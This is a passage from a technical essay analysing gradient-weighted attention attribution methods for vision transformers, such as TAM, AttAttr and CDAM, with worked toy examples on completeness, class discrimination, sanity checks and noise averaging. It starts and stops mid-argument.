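The sum has to include all the heads. One head's attributions do not generally add up to the effect of removing that head, because the integral scales the attention weights of all the heads together. Hao and colleagues sum the attributions over the heads to get one matrix per layer.

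When the attention weights in one layer are zero, the residual connection still carries the tokens to the next layer. $F(0)$ is therefore the score of the network without that attention step, not the score of a blank image. AttAttr divides up the amount that the layer's attention adds to the score, which can be small even for an input that the network classifies confidently.

For the same reason, adding the totals of different layers does not give a meaningful number. If a score falls from 1 to 0 when the attention in either of two layers is set to 0, each layer's attributions sum to 1, and the two layers' attributions sum to 2. Hao and colleagues combine layers by building a tree. They start from the token with the largest total attribution and work downwards, adding strong connections from tokens in the tree to tokens not yet in it. The result is a diagram of which words interact in which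 layer, rather than a heat map over the input.

The intermediate steps of AttAttr use attention matrices $\alpha A$ that no input could lead the network to compute, because their rows sum to $\alpha$ and a softmax always produces rows that sum to one. Since $(\alpha A)V = \alpha(AV)$, scaling the attention shrinks the output of every head while keeping its pattern of attention. Gradients near $\alpha = 0$ thus describe the network in a state that its own softmax never produces, much as gradients near a black image describe its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. TAM has only the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because its dimmed images pass through the real softmax and the attention rows sum to one at every step.

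### The factor missing from TAM

The capped score also shows why TAM's averages do not sum to any particular quantity. TAM's path brightens the image, so the example must assume how the network responds. Suppose the attention stays at 0.6 throughout, and the value vector's contribution grows in proportion to brightness, from 0 to 2 units per unit of attention. The score along the path is then $\min(1.2\alpha, 1)$, which again reaches its cap at $\alpha = 5/6$.

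The derivative with respect to the attention weight is $2\alpha$ before that point and 0 after it. Its average is $(5/6)^2 \approx 0.694$, which is TAM's weight $W_c$. Multiplying $W_c$ by the attention weight of 0.6 gives about 0.417. Neither number equals the score's actual increase, which was 1.

The chain rule shows what is missing. Leaving out the index for heads, the score changes along TAM's path at the rate

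$$\frac{dF}{d\alpha} = \sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial F}{\partial A_{ij}}\,\frac{dA_{ij}}{d\alpha} \;+\; \text{effects through the value vectors and the residual connection}.$$

TAM averages $\partial F/\partial A_{ij}$ but leaves out $dA_{ij}/d\alpha$, the rate at which the attention weight changes as the image brightens. The weight TAM applies to the attention map is therefore an averaged gradient, not strictly IG.

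Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, keep both factors. They define the conductance of a hidden unit $y$, which in this notation is

$$\mathrm{Cond}(y) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha.$$

The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to the change in score from baseline to input. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, show that conductance is equivalent to integrated gradients on the hidden layer. The path is then the one the hidden layer follows as the input changes, and it is usually curved.

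In the capped example, the attention weight stays constant, so its conductance is 0, and the value vector's contribution gets a conductance of 1. AttAttr gave the same attention weight the whole score. Both results are correct for their own baseline, because conductance measures the change from a blank image, where the attention is the same and only the patch's content differs, while AttAttr measures the change from zero attention.

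TAM would still not be complete with the missing factor added. The completeness proof for conductance requires a layer that all the information passes through, but information can bypass the attention weights through the value vectors and the residual connection. The conductances of the attention weights add up to only the first sum in the equation above, integrated along the path.

Removing the factor $dy/d\alpha$ from conductance gives what Dhamdhere and colleagues call internal influence. For an attention weight and a zero baseline, this equals TAM's weight before the ReLU. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) defines influence as the average gradient over any chosen distribution of inputs, which reduces to the plain gradient when the distribution has only one input. TAM uses a uniform distribution along the line from the baseline to the image.

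Dhamdhere and colleagues use a two-step network to show that internal influence can have the wrong sign. The first step computes $y = -x$ and the second passes $y$ on unchanged. When $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. The hidden unit's internal influence is +1 because the output always rises with $y$, but its conductance is −1 because $y$ falls.

TAM finally multiplies its weight by attention, but this does not supply the missing distance, because attention is not zero at the start of TAM's path. The softmax gives a blank image attention weights that sum to one, as it does for any other image. If the weight on some patch is 0.7 for the blank image and 0.6 for the photograph, it has changed by −0.1, but TAM multiplies by 0.6, as if the weight had started at zero.

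To see how much this factor matters in a real network, Dhamdhere and colleagues switched off filters one at a time in Inception, a convolutional image classifier, and recorded how far the logit fell. Over 100 images, the drop correlated at 0.79 with conductance and 0.49 with internal influence. Switching off the filters with the highest conductance changed the predicted class after an average of 3.7 filters, while switching off the top ten by internal influence changed it for only 5 of the 100 images.

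That is a large gap, but it probably overstates the problem for TAM. Filters in a convolutional network can have very different ranges of activity, whereas attention weights all lie between 0 and 1. TAM also multiplies by attention afterwards, which brings the size of the unit back in, and internal influence has no such step. In the same experiment, the plain gradient times the unit's activation had a correlation of 0.92, higher than conductance, which raises doubt about whether integration helps. Dhamdhere and colleagues discount this result because switching off one filter at a time is close to computing a gradient, so the test favours that measure.

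TAM's ReLU removes all evidence against the class, which takes the method further from completeness. Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, ask why most gradient-weighted attention methods keep only positive gradients. In their examples with two animals in one picture, keeping the negative gradients reduced background noise and gave the other animal negative values. With a single object, the same change produced poor maps until they added a second class for contrast. They used plain gradients without integrating them along a path, so this does not directly test TAM, but it suggests that the ReLU is partly a practical fix for pictures of one object.

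### Integrated CDAM scales the tokens

Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, use neither pixels nor attention weights but the tokens that enter the last block. In plain CDAM, the importance of token $i$ is

$$S_i = \sum_j T_{ij}\,\frac{\partial F_c}{\partial T_{ij}},$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the $j$-th number in the token's vector and $F_c$ is the logit. Integrated CDAM replaces the gradient with an average along the straight line from a baseline $\tilde T$ to $T$:

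$$S_i^{\mathrm{IG}} = \sum_j \big(T_{ij} - \tilde T_{ij}\big)\,\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial F_c\big(\tilde T + \tfrac{k}{n}(T - \tilde T)\big)}{\partial T_{ij}}.$$

The baseline is zero and $n = 50$. Brocki and colleagues point out that the axioms of IG hold for the tokens because the tokens fill all three roles. The 50 steps take less computation than they would with TAM's path. The image passes through the earlier blocks once, and only the last block and the classifier run again for each step, whereas TAM sends every dimmed image through the whole network.

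The tokens in these formulas are the ones after layer normalisation, which rescales each token before the attention step. Brocki and colleagues found that gradients with respect to the normalised tokens gave far better results than gradients with respect to the tokens before normalisation. They report this as an experimental finding, but it also has a mathematical explanation. Layer normalisation subtracts a token's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so doubling the token leaves the result unchanged. In the last block, a patch token can affect the class score only through its normalised version, and scaling the original token therefore has almost no effect on the score. The sum $\sum_j T_{ij}\,\partial F_c/\partial T_{ij}$ measures this effect, so it is close to zero for every patch. An integrated version that scaled the tokens before normalisation would have the same problem along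 nearly all of its path.

The formula for CDAM does not contain attention weights, so it is not obvious why CDAM should count as an attention map. Brocki and colleagues observed that tokens with no attention from the class token always had a CDAM score of zero. They conclude that CDAM multiplies the attention by the token's relevance to the class, but say they have no theoretical argument for why the remaining terms in their derivation vanish.

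Those terms do not have to vanish. Consider one head, ignore the small bias terms, and write $o = \sum_m A_mV_m$ for the head's output at the class token, $g$ for the gradient of the class score with respect to $o$, and $z_i$ for the match between the class token's query and patch $i$'s key, before the softmax. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$S_i = A_i\Big[\,g\cdot V_i \;+\; z_i\, g\cdot(V_i - o)\Big].$$

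The first term is the attention weight times the derivative of the score with respect to that weight, the same product that separated the elephant from the zebra in the toy network. The second term arises because changing the token also changes how much attention it receives. Both terms contain $A_i$, the second because a softmax weight close to zero barely changes when its input does. Plain CDAM is therefore proportional to attention in each head, though the factor in brackets is more complicated than Brocki and colleagues assume.

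The attention pattern also changes along the integrated path. When all the tokens are close to zero, their keys are nearly identical, and the class token spreads its attention almost evenly over them. The final pattern forms as the tokens grow. AttAttr instead uses the final pattern throughout and changes only its strength. CDAM's intermediate attention rows sum to one, but the tokens they are computed from are much smaller than any that layer normalisation normally produces.

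Completeness in CDAM has a narrow scope. By the last block, each token already contains information from many patches, and Brocki and colleagues say that CDAM explains this block and the classifier rather than the whole transformer. The class token also enters the block and gets a share of the total. A map over the patches leaves that share out, so the visible values may not add up to the change in score.

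### Averaging more than the gradient

Two related methods also scale attention matrices from zero but average something other than the gradient. *Deep Integrated Explanations* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2023) first proves completeness for a path in any hidden layer. It then replaces the gradient in the integral with a combination of the scaled attention and its gradient, because this gave better explanations in experiments. For vision transformers, the combination is Gradient Rollout, which multiplies each attention matrix by its gradient, entry by entry, and applies rollout to the results. The method, DIX, uses ten steps and averages the maps from the last two or three blocks.

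With this change, completeness no longer holds. If the combination is the scaled weight times its gradient, the capped example gives 0.6 times the integral of $0.6\alpha \times 2$ over the part of the path before the cap, which is 0.25. The patch still gets credit, unlike with the plain gradient, but only a quarter of the score. The extra factor of $\alpha$ gives more weight to gradients near the actual attention matrix. This reduces the influence of the unnatural matrices near zero, but it also increases the influence of the end of the path, where saturation is most likely.

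Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA), described in *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2023), puts one integration path inside another. The basic version scales the image, as TAM does, and for each scaled image it scales the last block's attention matrices from zero, as AttAttr does. With ten steps per path, this takes 100 combinations, and a version that also scales the second-to-last block's attention takes 1,000. Processing many combinations at once on a graphics card shortens the wait but does not reduce the amount of computation.

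IIA's attributions do not sum to the average amount that the last block's attention adds to the score across all the brightness levels. They would if IIA averaged plain gradients instead of using Gradient Rollout. Barkan and colleagues found that adding the matrices in Gradient Rollout worked about as well as multiplying them. Multiplication traces information from block to block, so this tracing may contribute less to the quality of such maps than the theory behind rollout suggests.

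IIA and DIX both use zero attention as the baseline, but there are other ways to represent missing information. *BEE* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2024) draws baselines at random from several types, including constant values, blurred versions of the internal representation, noise, and representations of training images. The method learns which types do well on a chosen evaluation measure, generates several maps for each image and keeps the one that scores best. A good result on the same measure is partly due to this selection, so it is weak evidence that the chosen baseline represents missing information better than zero does.

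## Where class discrimination comes from

TAM, AttAttr and CDAM average gradients along different paths and multiply the averages by different quantities, but all three differentiate the score of one chosen class, which makes their maps depend on that class. When the score is a logit, its derivative is exactly the product of a factor that depends on the class and one that does not. Averaging along the path changes only the second factor.

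### The gradient with respect to one attention weight

Consider one head in the last block. Let $A_j$ be the weight with which the class token attends to token $j$, $V_j$ that token's value vector, and $o$ the head's output at the class token:

$$o = \sum_j A_jV_j.$$

If $A_j$ grows by a small amount $\varepsilon$ and nothing else changes, $o$ moves by $\varepsilon V_j$. Write $g_c = \partial F_c/\partial o$ for the gradient of the class score at the head's output. The score then changes by $\varepsilon V_j\cdot g_c$, so

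$$\frac{\partial F_c}{\partial A_j} = V_j\cdot g_c.$$

The value vector $V_j$ holds what the head passes on from patch $j$, and it is the same for every class. The vector $g_c$ points in the direction in which changing the head's output raises the score of class $c$ fastest. Replacing "elephant" with "zebra" therefore changes $g_c$ but not $V_j$.

For a logit, one can go a step further. The classifier is a linear layer, so $F_c = w_c\cdot z + b_c$, where $z$ is the final state of the class token, $w_c$ the trained weights for class $c$ and $b_c$ a constant. With $J$ for the matrix of derivatives of $z$ with respect to $o$, the chain rule gives

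$$\frac{\partial F_c}{\partial A_j} = w_c\cdot (JV_j).$$

Along TAM's path, $J$ and $V_j$ change as the image brightens, but $w_c$ stays fixed and comes out of the average:

$$\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m \frac{\partial F_c}{\partial A_j}\bigg|_{k} = w_c\cdot\left[\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m J^{(k)}V_j^{(k)}\right],$$

where $k$ labels the step. The bracket does not contain the class. Averaging may give a better picture of how a patch affects the final state of the class token, but the class comes in through $w_c$, which a single gradient contains as well. The same argument applies to AttAttr and CDAM. It also implies that two breeds of dog with nearly identical weights $w_c$ get nearly identical maps, however many steps the path has.

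The derivation covers only the class token's row of the attention matrix because, as noted for TAM, all the other rows have zero gradient in the last block. If patch 5 attended more to patch 9 in block 12, this would change only the final state of patch 5, which the classifier does not use. The same change in block 11 could affect the classifier's output, because the class token can still attend to patch 5 in block 12.

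Chefer and colleagues encountered this when they adapted Grad-CAM, which weights a convolutional network's last feature map by class gradients. At the output of the last block, the gradient was zero for every token except the class token, so they used the last attention layer instead. A classifier that averaged all the final tokens would give every row a gradient.

### A cat and a dog

Suppose an image has a cat patch and a dog patch, and the class token gives each an attention of 0.5. Their value vectors are (2, 0) and (0, 2), the cat score is the first coordinate of the head's output, and the dog score is the second. The output is

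$$0.5\,(2,0) + 0.5\,(0,2) = (1,1).$$

The attention map is (0.5, 0.5) for both classes. For "cat", $g_c = (1,0)$, and its dot products with the two value vectors are 2 and 0. Multiplying these by the attention weights gives the map (1, 0). For "dog", $g_c = (0,1)$, the dot products are 0 and 2, and the map is (0, 1).

In this example, the scores are linear in the attention weights, so the gradient is the same at every step of AttAttr's integral and the average equals the plain gradient. Averaging the attention matrices along the path without any gradient would give (0.25, 0.25) for both animals, so the integral cannot distinguish the classes by itself.

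The integral can, however, recover a distinction that saturation has hidden. If both scores are capped at 0.8, the output (1, 1) lies above both caps, so all the gradients at the input are zero and the plain maps for cat and dog are both (0, 0). On AttAttr's path from zero attention, the relevant gradient is 2 until $\alpha = 0.8$ and 0 afterwards, which averages to 1.6. Multiplied by the attention of 0.5, this gives (0.8, 0) for "cat" and (0, 0.8) for "dog". The class information still comes from $g_c$, but the integral also includes points where $g_c$ has not vanished.

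### What ReLU discards

A patch can also count against a class, as the zebra did against "elephant" in the earlier toy network. More attention to the zebra would lower the elephant score, while more attention to a patch of empty sky might not change it. After a ReLU, both patches have the same score, so the map no longer shows this difference.

The maps for the two animals still differ after the ReLU, so the ReLU isn't the source of class discrimination either. Yuan and colleagues include it in TAM to remove noise, which is also the purpose of the integral. Brocki and colleagues keep the negative values in CDAM and draw them in blue, with the positive ones in orange. The signs can be tested by masking a blue region, which should raise the logit.

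The result also depends on where the ReLU is applied. If a patch has a gradient of 3 in one head and −3 in another, applying the ReLU to each head before averaging gives 1.5, while averaging first gives 0. TAM averages over brightness levels before applying the ReLU, so positive and negative gradients at different levels cancel. In the 2020 method of Chefer and colleagues, the ReLU acts on the product of a gradient and a relevance score that can also be negative, so two negative factors give a positive entry, which the ReLU keeps.

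The ReLU's cutoff at zero causes another problem, because a change to the network that leaves its scores the same can move a patch's value above zero. In the cat and dog example, adding (1, 1) to both value vectors makes them (3, 1) and (1, 3). If the next layer subtracts (1, 1) again, the network gives the same scores as the original for every image, because the attention weights sum to one. But the gradients for "cat" are now 3 and 1 instead of 2 and 0, and the map is (1.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 0). The dog patch, which was irrelevant to "cat", now shows mild support for it, and the ReLU doesn't remove it.

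A real value map often includes a learned constant of this kind, and training does not determine how it is split between the value vectors and the next layer. Gradient-weighted attention therefore violates implementation invariance, one of the properties that motivated IG. Averaging along TAM's path does not restore it, because the average also includes the offset. The offset leaves only the differences between patches unchanged, so in both versions moving attention from the dog patch to the cat patch raises the cat score at a rate of 2.

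### Logits and probabilities

The choice between logit and probability also affects what the map shows. Write $\ell_k$ for the logit of class $k$ and $p_k$ for its probability. Differentiating the final softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial A_j} = p_c\left(\frac{\partial \ell_c}{\partial A_j} - \sum_k p_k\frac{\partial \ell_k}{\partial A_j}\right).$$

Unlike a logit map, which marks the patches that raise the score of class $c$, a probability map marks those that raise it more than they raise the scores of competing classes.

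The difference can be large, as in one of the misclassified photographs that Yuan and colleagues discuss. Its label is "sorrel", a reddish-brown horse, but the network gives "sorrel" a logit of 9.824 and a probability of 5.5%, and "worm fence" a logit of 12.663 and a probability of 93.7%. By the formula, apart from small terms for the other classes, the gradient of the horse's probability is about 0.052 times the gradient of the horse's logit minus 0.052 times the gradient of the fence's logit. The gradient of the fence's probability is about 0.059 times the gradient of the fence's logit minus 0.052 times the gradient of the horse's logit. Without a ReLU, the two probability maps are therefore almost negatives of each other. The logits have no such constraint, so a patch can support both classes.

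As in the fireboat example, the gradient nearly vanishes when the network gives class $c$ a probability $p_c$ close to 1, because the two terms in the bracket then almost cancel. The gradient is also tiny when $p_c$ is close to 0, because $p_c$ is one of its factors.

For a single gradient, this shrinkage often matters little because the map is rescaled when it is drawn. In an average over a path, it changes how much each step counts. Steps with an intermediate class probability dominate, and steps with a probability near 0 or 1 contribute almost nothing. This weighting also depends on the class, so with probabilities $w_c$ can no longer simply be factored out of the average. A single probability gradient depends on the class too, so class discrimination still doesn't require the integral, but it is worth reporting whether the target is the logit or the probability. Brocki and colleagues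 specify the logit. Yuan and colleagues define $F_c$ as the objective function for the target class, which could mean either.

### Two animals and twenty classes

Yuan and colleagues offer pictures and one numerical test as evidence that TAM discriminates between classes. The pictures pair an elephant with a zebra, a tiger cat with a bull mastiff, a dog with a bird and a dog with a cat. Rollout gives the same map for a picture whichever animal is requested. The 2020 method of Chefer and colleagues highlights part of the requested animal, while TAM covers more of it, including the zebra's stripes. The examples are few and chosen, and both class-specific methods separate the animals in them.

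The numerical test uses PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with outlines for 20 kinds of object. Yuan and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 classifier on labels that name the objects in a picture but not their positions. They then computed a map for each class, used a threshold to mark the background, and compared the resulting segmentation with the outlines. TAM reached an mIoU of 49.58% on the 1,449 validation images, against 31.92% for the method of Chefer and colleagues. On the test images, the scores were 51.28% and 32.77%. The test left out raw attention and rollout because they cannot produce a separate map for each class.

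This is better evidence than the pictures, since a map that marked the cat when the target was the dog would lose overlap on both. In one photograph of a dog, a cat and a sofa, TAM's overlaps were 66.07%, 51.01% and 37.25%, compared with 27.93%, 16.71% and 34.79%. In a photograph of a cat and a potted plant, TAM's overlap was much higher on the cat but lower on the plant, at 40.73% against 57.48%.

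But the gap of nearly 18 points does not show how much the integral contributes, because TAM also differs from its rival in other ways. It uses attention instead of propagated relevance, takes gradients only in the last block, and applies them after tracing attention back instead of within each block. The VOC comparison does not include a version of TAM with a plain gradient. Yuan and colleagues did remove the integral in an ablation, but they tested it on ImageNet with measures that do not require a method to tell classes apart.

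TAM's lead on VOC may not be mainly about class discrimination. In a separate test on ImageNet, Yuan and colleagues measured how much of a map's weight falls inside a box around the target object. The share was 55.83% for the method of Chefer and colleagues, 55.26% for TAM and 55.76% for TAM with early stopping. When they divided the weight inside the box by the area of the box, the older method scored 1.26%, compared with 9.43% for TAM and 5.62% for TAM with early stopping. The older maps were about as well placed but covered much less of the object. A segmentation test penalises thin coverage heavily, so at least part of TAM's lead probably comes from fuller maps.

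### Class-specific maps without an integral

Chefer and colleagues had already obtained class-specific maps from a single gradient. Their 2020 method multiplies the gradient by relevance scores instead of attention. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which gives the chosen class a relevance of one and distributes it backwards through the network.

They also measured class discrimination in the perturbation tests by computing each map twice, once for the class the network predicted and once for the true class. A class-specific method should do better with the true class, because the tests measure accuracy.

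| Method | Negative perturbation (higher is better): predicted → true class | Positive perturbation (lower is better): predicted → true class |
|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues | 54.16 → 55.04 | 17.03 → 16.04 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.52 → 42.02 | 34.06 → 33.56 |
| LRP | 43.49 → 43.49 | 41.94 → 41.93 |
| Partial LRP (last attention layer) | 50.49 → 50.49 | 19.64 → 19.64 |

The two methods that weight by a gradient in the attention layers improve, while the two LRP baselines barely change, even though LRP also starts from the chosen class. The improvements are small, but the predicted and true classes differ only when the network is wrong, so most images cannot contribute to them. Grad-CAM's poor scores show that a map can respond to the class and still be a bad explanation.

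When Chefer and colleagues replaced the gradient with attention in their own method, mIoU fell from 61.95 to 59.88. This small drop reflects the measure more than the gradient, since segmenting one labelled object seldom requires a method to choose between two objects.

A few months later the same group dropped the relevance propagation. In *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) multiply the gradient by the attention weight itself. For a vision transformer, this gives the gradient-weighted formula quoted earlier in Wu and colleagues' notation. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass. Brocki and colleagues considered this method the most class-discriminative for vision transformers before their own, and used it as a baseline in their class-sensitivity benchmark.

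The simplification reduces accuracy. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares both methods on ViT-B/16 with 565 images, measuring how much of the map lies inside the object's outline. The 2021 method scored 0.533 and took 0.03 seconds per image, while the 2020 method scored 0.615 and took 0.15 seconds. A plain gradient with respect to the pixels scored 0.411.

*LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the attention weights and uses only the gradient. It computes a class score from the tokens of each layer, takes the positive part of the score's gradient with respect to that layer's attention, and averages over layers. One test requires a separate map for every class in a picture, using OpenImages V7, where annotators marked points as lying on or off named objects. With a ViT-B/16 trained on images and captions, LeGrad reached an overlap of 48.38%, against 5.87%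 for the 2021 method of Chefer and colleagues. The fixed threshold of 0.5 may partly explain the 2021 method's low score, since it discards most of a map that has a few strong peaks. LeGrad still locates many different classes without an integral. *FocusViT* (2026) combines attention with class-specific gradients and claims competitive class sensitivity.

Integrated gradients on pixels has both a class gradient and an integral, but Chefer and colleagues observe that in practice its maps look similar whichever class one chooses. A class gradient is therefore not always enough to make a map class-specific. Chefer and colleagues suggest that visually prominent regions blur the class signal in methods that go all the way back to the input. Brocki and colleagues likewise think that CDAM and Grad-CAM respond to the class because they stop at high-level features. If this is right, class discrimination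 depends more on the layer where a method takes its gradient than on the number of points where it does so.

### Randomisation tests

Destroying what the network has learned is one way to check whether a map depends on the class gradient. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two such tests. In the first, they replaced the weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the classifier down to the input, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

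The first test bears directly on class discrimination because it starts by replacing the classifier's weights $w_c$, through which the class enters the gradient of a logit. If a map changes little after this replacement, it cannot depend much on those weights.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU on the way back, hardly changed when the weights were randomized. For IG, the rank correlation between old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized when computed on signed values, but stayed high on absolute values. In the absolute-value maps, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had been randomized. Adebayo and colleagues attribute this to the multiplication by the input, whose structure dominates the product.

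TAM multiplies by traced attention instead of pixels, but this raises the same concern. Randomizing the classifier weights leaves every attention matrix unchanged, so the list $s$ stays the same and only the gradient factor $W_c$ can change. A strong pattern in $s$ could make the maps look alike even if $W_c$ changed completely.

Recent results on vision transformers fit this worry, but they also depend heavily on how similarity is measured. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a vision transformer for medical images, IG changed most when all the weights were randomized, with a cosine similarity of 0.628 between the old and new maps. A gradient-weighted version of rollout kept a cosine similarity close to 1, although its patch ranking deteriorated. The network's built-in explanation kept a cosine similarity of 0.963, but the overlap between its top 10% of patches before and after was only 0.109,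 about the level expected by chance. Smooth maps without negative values have a high cosine similarity whatever they highlight, so a high value does not prove that a method ignores the weights.

Passing the test is weak evidence too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such checks necessary but not sufficient, and the task can determine the outcome. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses images with several objects, only one of which determines the label. Plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted that object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. This design is closer to a test of class discrimination, because the experimenter knows which object the map should highlight.

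Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two deeper objections. Residual connections carry information around a randomised layer, so the network's output may change little, and a faithful map should then change little too. They demonstrate this on a convolutional network, but every block of a vision transformer also has residual connections. They also prove that maps of pure noise get nearly the best possible score, because the test favours maps that differ before and after randomisation, and independent noise patterns are dissimilar. In their experiments, guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients on the randomisation test but better when they covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output. A method that averages gradients to remove noise could therefore look worse on a randomisation test than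 the plain gradient it improves on.

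## What averaging along the path does to gradient noise

Yuan and colleagues attribute the noise in plain gradients to saturation and to artefacts of the activation functions, and they expect integration to reduce it. Saturation removes the signal, so the gradient no longer shows that a feature mattered. Activation functions can add fluctuation by making the gradient jump between two almost identical images. Averaging along a path can help with both problems, but for different reasons and by different amounts.

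### Missing signal and rapid fluctuation

A saturated gradient can be smooth and still useless, as in the ReLU example. But a map of saturated gradients often looks noisy, because plotting rescales the values so that the small ones that remain fill the colour scale. Averaging along the path helps because the path includes points where the gradient has not saturated.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied rapid gradient fluctuation in networks simple enough to plot, with one input, one output and 200 ReLU units in every hidden layer. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, the derivative was what they call shattered. It looked like white noise, in which the value at one point gives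 no information about the value at the next.

The gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over all routes from input to output that pass only through active units, and each route contributes the product of its weights. For two typical inputs, only half of the units that are active for one are also active for the other. The share of routes active for both inputs therefore halves with every layer, and after $L$ layers the correlation between the two gradients is $1/2^L$. For 20 layers, the correlation is about one millionth.

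Residual connections slow this decay because they let a route skip the units in a layer. For networks that also normalise their activations and scale each layer's contribution by a factor $\beta$, Balduzzi and colleagues find that the correlation falls roughly as $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$. With $L = 100$ layers, they predict a correlation of 0.7 for $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.1 for $\beta = 1$.

These results all apply to networks with random weights. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training, but they leave open how shattering and training interact. The slower decay for residual networks is the better guide to vision transformers, which have residual connections, but the theorems don't cover attention or layer normalisation.

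### How much an average can remove

A simple model shows what averaging can do in the best case. It is an illustration, not a measurement of any network. Suppose that the gradient for one patch at step $k$ of the path is

$$G_k = s + \varepsilon_k,$$

where $s$ is a constant signal and $\varepsilon_k$ is a random fluctuation with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the fluctuations at TAM's 20 steps are independent, their average has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{20}$. The signal stays the same and the noise falls by a factor of about 4.5.

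But two neighbouring steps differ by only 5% of full brightness, so their fluctuations are probably similar. Suppose that the correlation between two points on the path falls exponentially with their distance, as $e^{-|\alpha-\alpha'|/\ell}$. With a correlation length $\ell$ of 0.1, two points a tenth of the path apart have a correlation of 0.37. Even with infinitely many steps, the variance of the average is then

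$$2\ell\left[1 - \ell\left(1 - e^{-1/\ell}\right)\right]\sigma^2 = 0.18\,\sigma^2.$$

The standard deviation is $0.42\sigma$, so the noise falls by at most a factor of about 2.4, however many steps are used. Averaging over the whole path reduces noise about as much as averaging between five and six independent gradients.

| Correlation length | Noise reduction with 20 steps | Limit with more steps |
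|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4.5 | none |
| 0.01 | 4.4 | 7.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Noise from shattered gradients is therefore the easiest to average away. Residual connections reduce shattering in transformers, but they should also make the remaining noise more correlated from step to step, and so harder to average away.

The signal is not constant along the path either. In the fireboat example, most of the rise in probability happened within the first 20% of brightness. A simple model of this has a signal of $2\sigma$ at the first four of 20 steps and zero at the other 16, with independent fluctuations. The plain gradient at the full image then contains no signal. The average over all 20 steps has a signal of $0.4\sigma$ and noise of $0.22\sigma$, a ratio of 1.8. A single gradient at any of the first four steps has a ratio of 2, and the average of just those four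 has a ratio of 4. The improvement over the plain gradient here comes from including dimmer images. Adding the 16 saturated steps reduces the signal by a larger factor than the noise.

Some steps can also be noisier than others. If one step fluctuates 20 times as much as each of the other 19, the average is about as noisy as a single gradient from a quieter step. A step close to the black baseline could plausibly behave like this, because the image there is so unlike the training data.

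### Why the average comes before the ReLU

TAM averages the gradients before applying the ReLU. The order matters because a ReLU turns fluctuation around zero into a positive mean. For a patch with no effect on the class score, the gradient is pure noise. If that noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, its mean after a ReLU is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.40\sigma$. Averaging 20 independent gradients before the ReLU lowers this to $0.09\sigma$. Applying the ReLU at each step and then averaging would leave it at $0.40\sigma$, however many steps there are. If the gradients are correlated along the path with a correlation length of 0.1, averaging first lowers the mean to $0.17\sigma$.

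With a single gradient, a relevant patch whose signal is $\sigma$ gets $1.08\sigma$ on average after the ReLU, less than three times as much as this irrelevant patch. Averaging 20 independent gradients before the ReLU changes the values to $1.00\sigma$ for the relevant patch and $0.09\sigma$ for the irrelevant one, a ratio of 11.

In TAM, the leftover positive values blur the final map and also add something to it that doesn't depend on the class. If every patch has an extra weight of $0.09\sigma$, the map contains a faint copy of the traced attention, which is the same for every class. Averaging weakens this copy, so it can indirectly sharpen the difference between two classes.

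InterpretDL's code applies the ReLU to each head separately, so averaging over the 12 heads leaves the mean at $0.09\sigma$. Averaging the heads before the ReLU would lower it to $0.026\sigma$ if their fluctuations were independent, but would also cancel real differences between heads.

### Noise that accumulates along the path

The model assumes that fluctuations have mean zero and so eventually cancel. *Guided Integrated Gradients* gives evidence against this for IG on pixels. It traces part of the speckle in IG maps to the path itself, and distinguishes this from other suspected causes, such as the choice of baseline and the approximation of the integral.

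The evidence is a comparison, at each point on the path, between the overall size of the gradient with respect to the pixels and the directional derivative, which measures how fast the score changes as the whole image brightens. The gradient was larger by an order of magnitude. In one example, the directional derivative was close to zero from 30% brightness onwards, but the gradient remained large. Most of the gradient therefore described changes in directions that the path never takes.

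Averaging can cancel these irrelevant components if they point in different directions at different steps. In a photograph of a house finch, however, the gradients at different points on the path were correlated, so the irrelevant components added up. Completeness does not prevent this, because it only fixes the sum over all pixels. If the score stays flat while one pixel accumulates +5 and another −5, the total is still correct.

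A function of two pixels, invented for illustration, shows how this can happen without any randomness:

$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 3x_1(1 - x_1)x_2,$$

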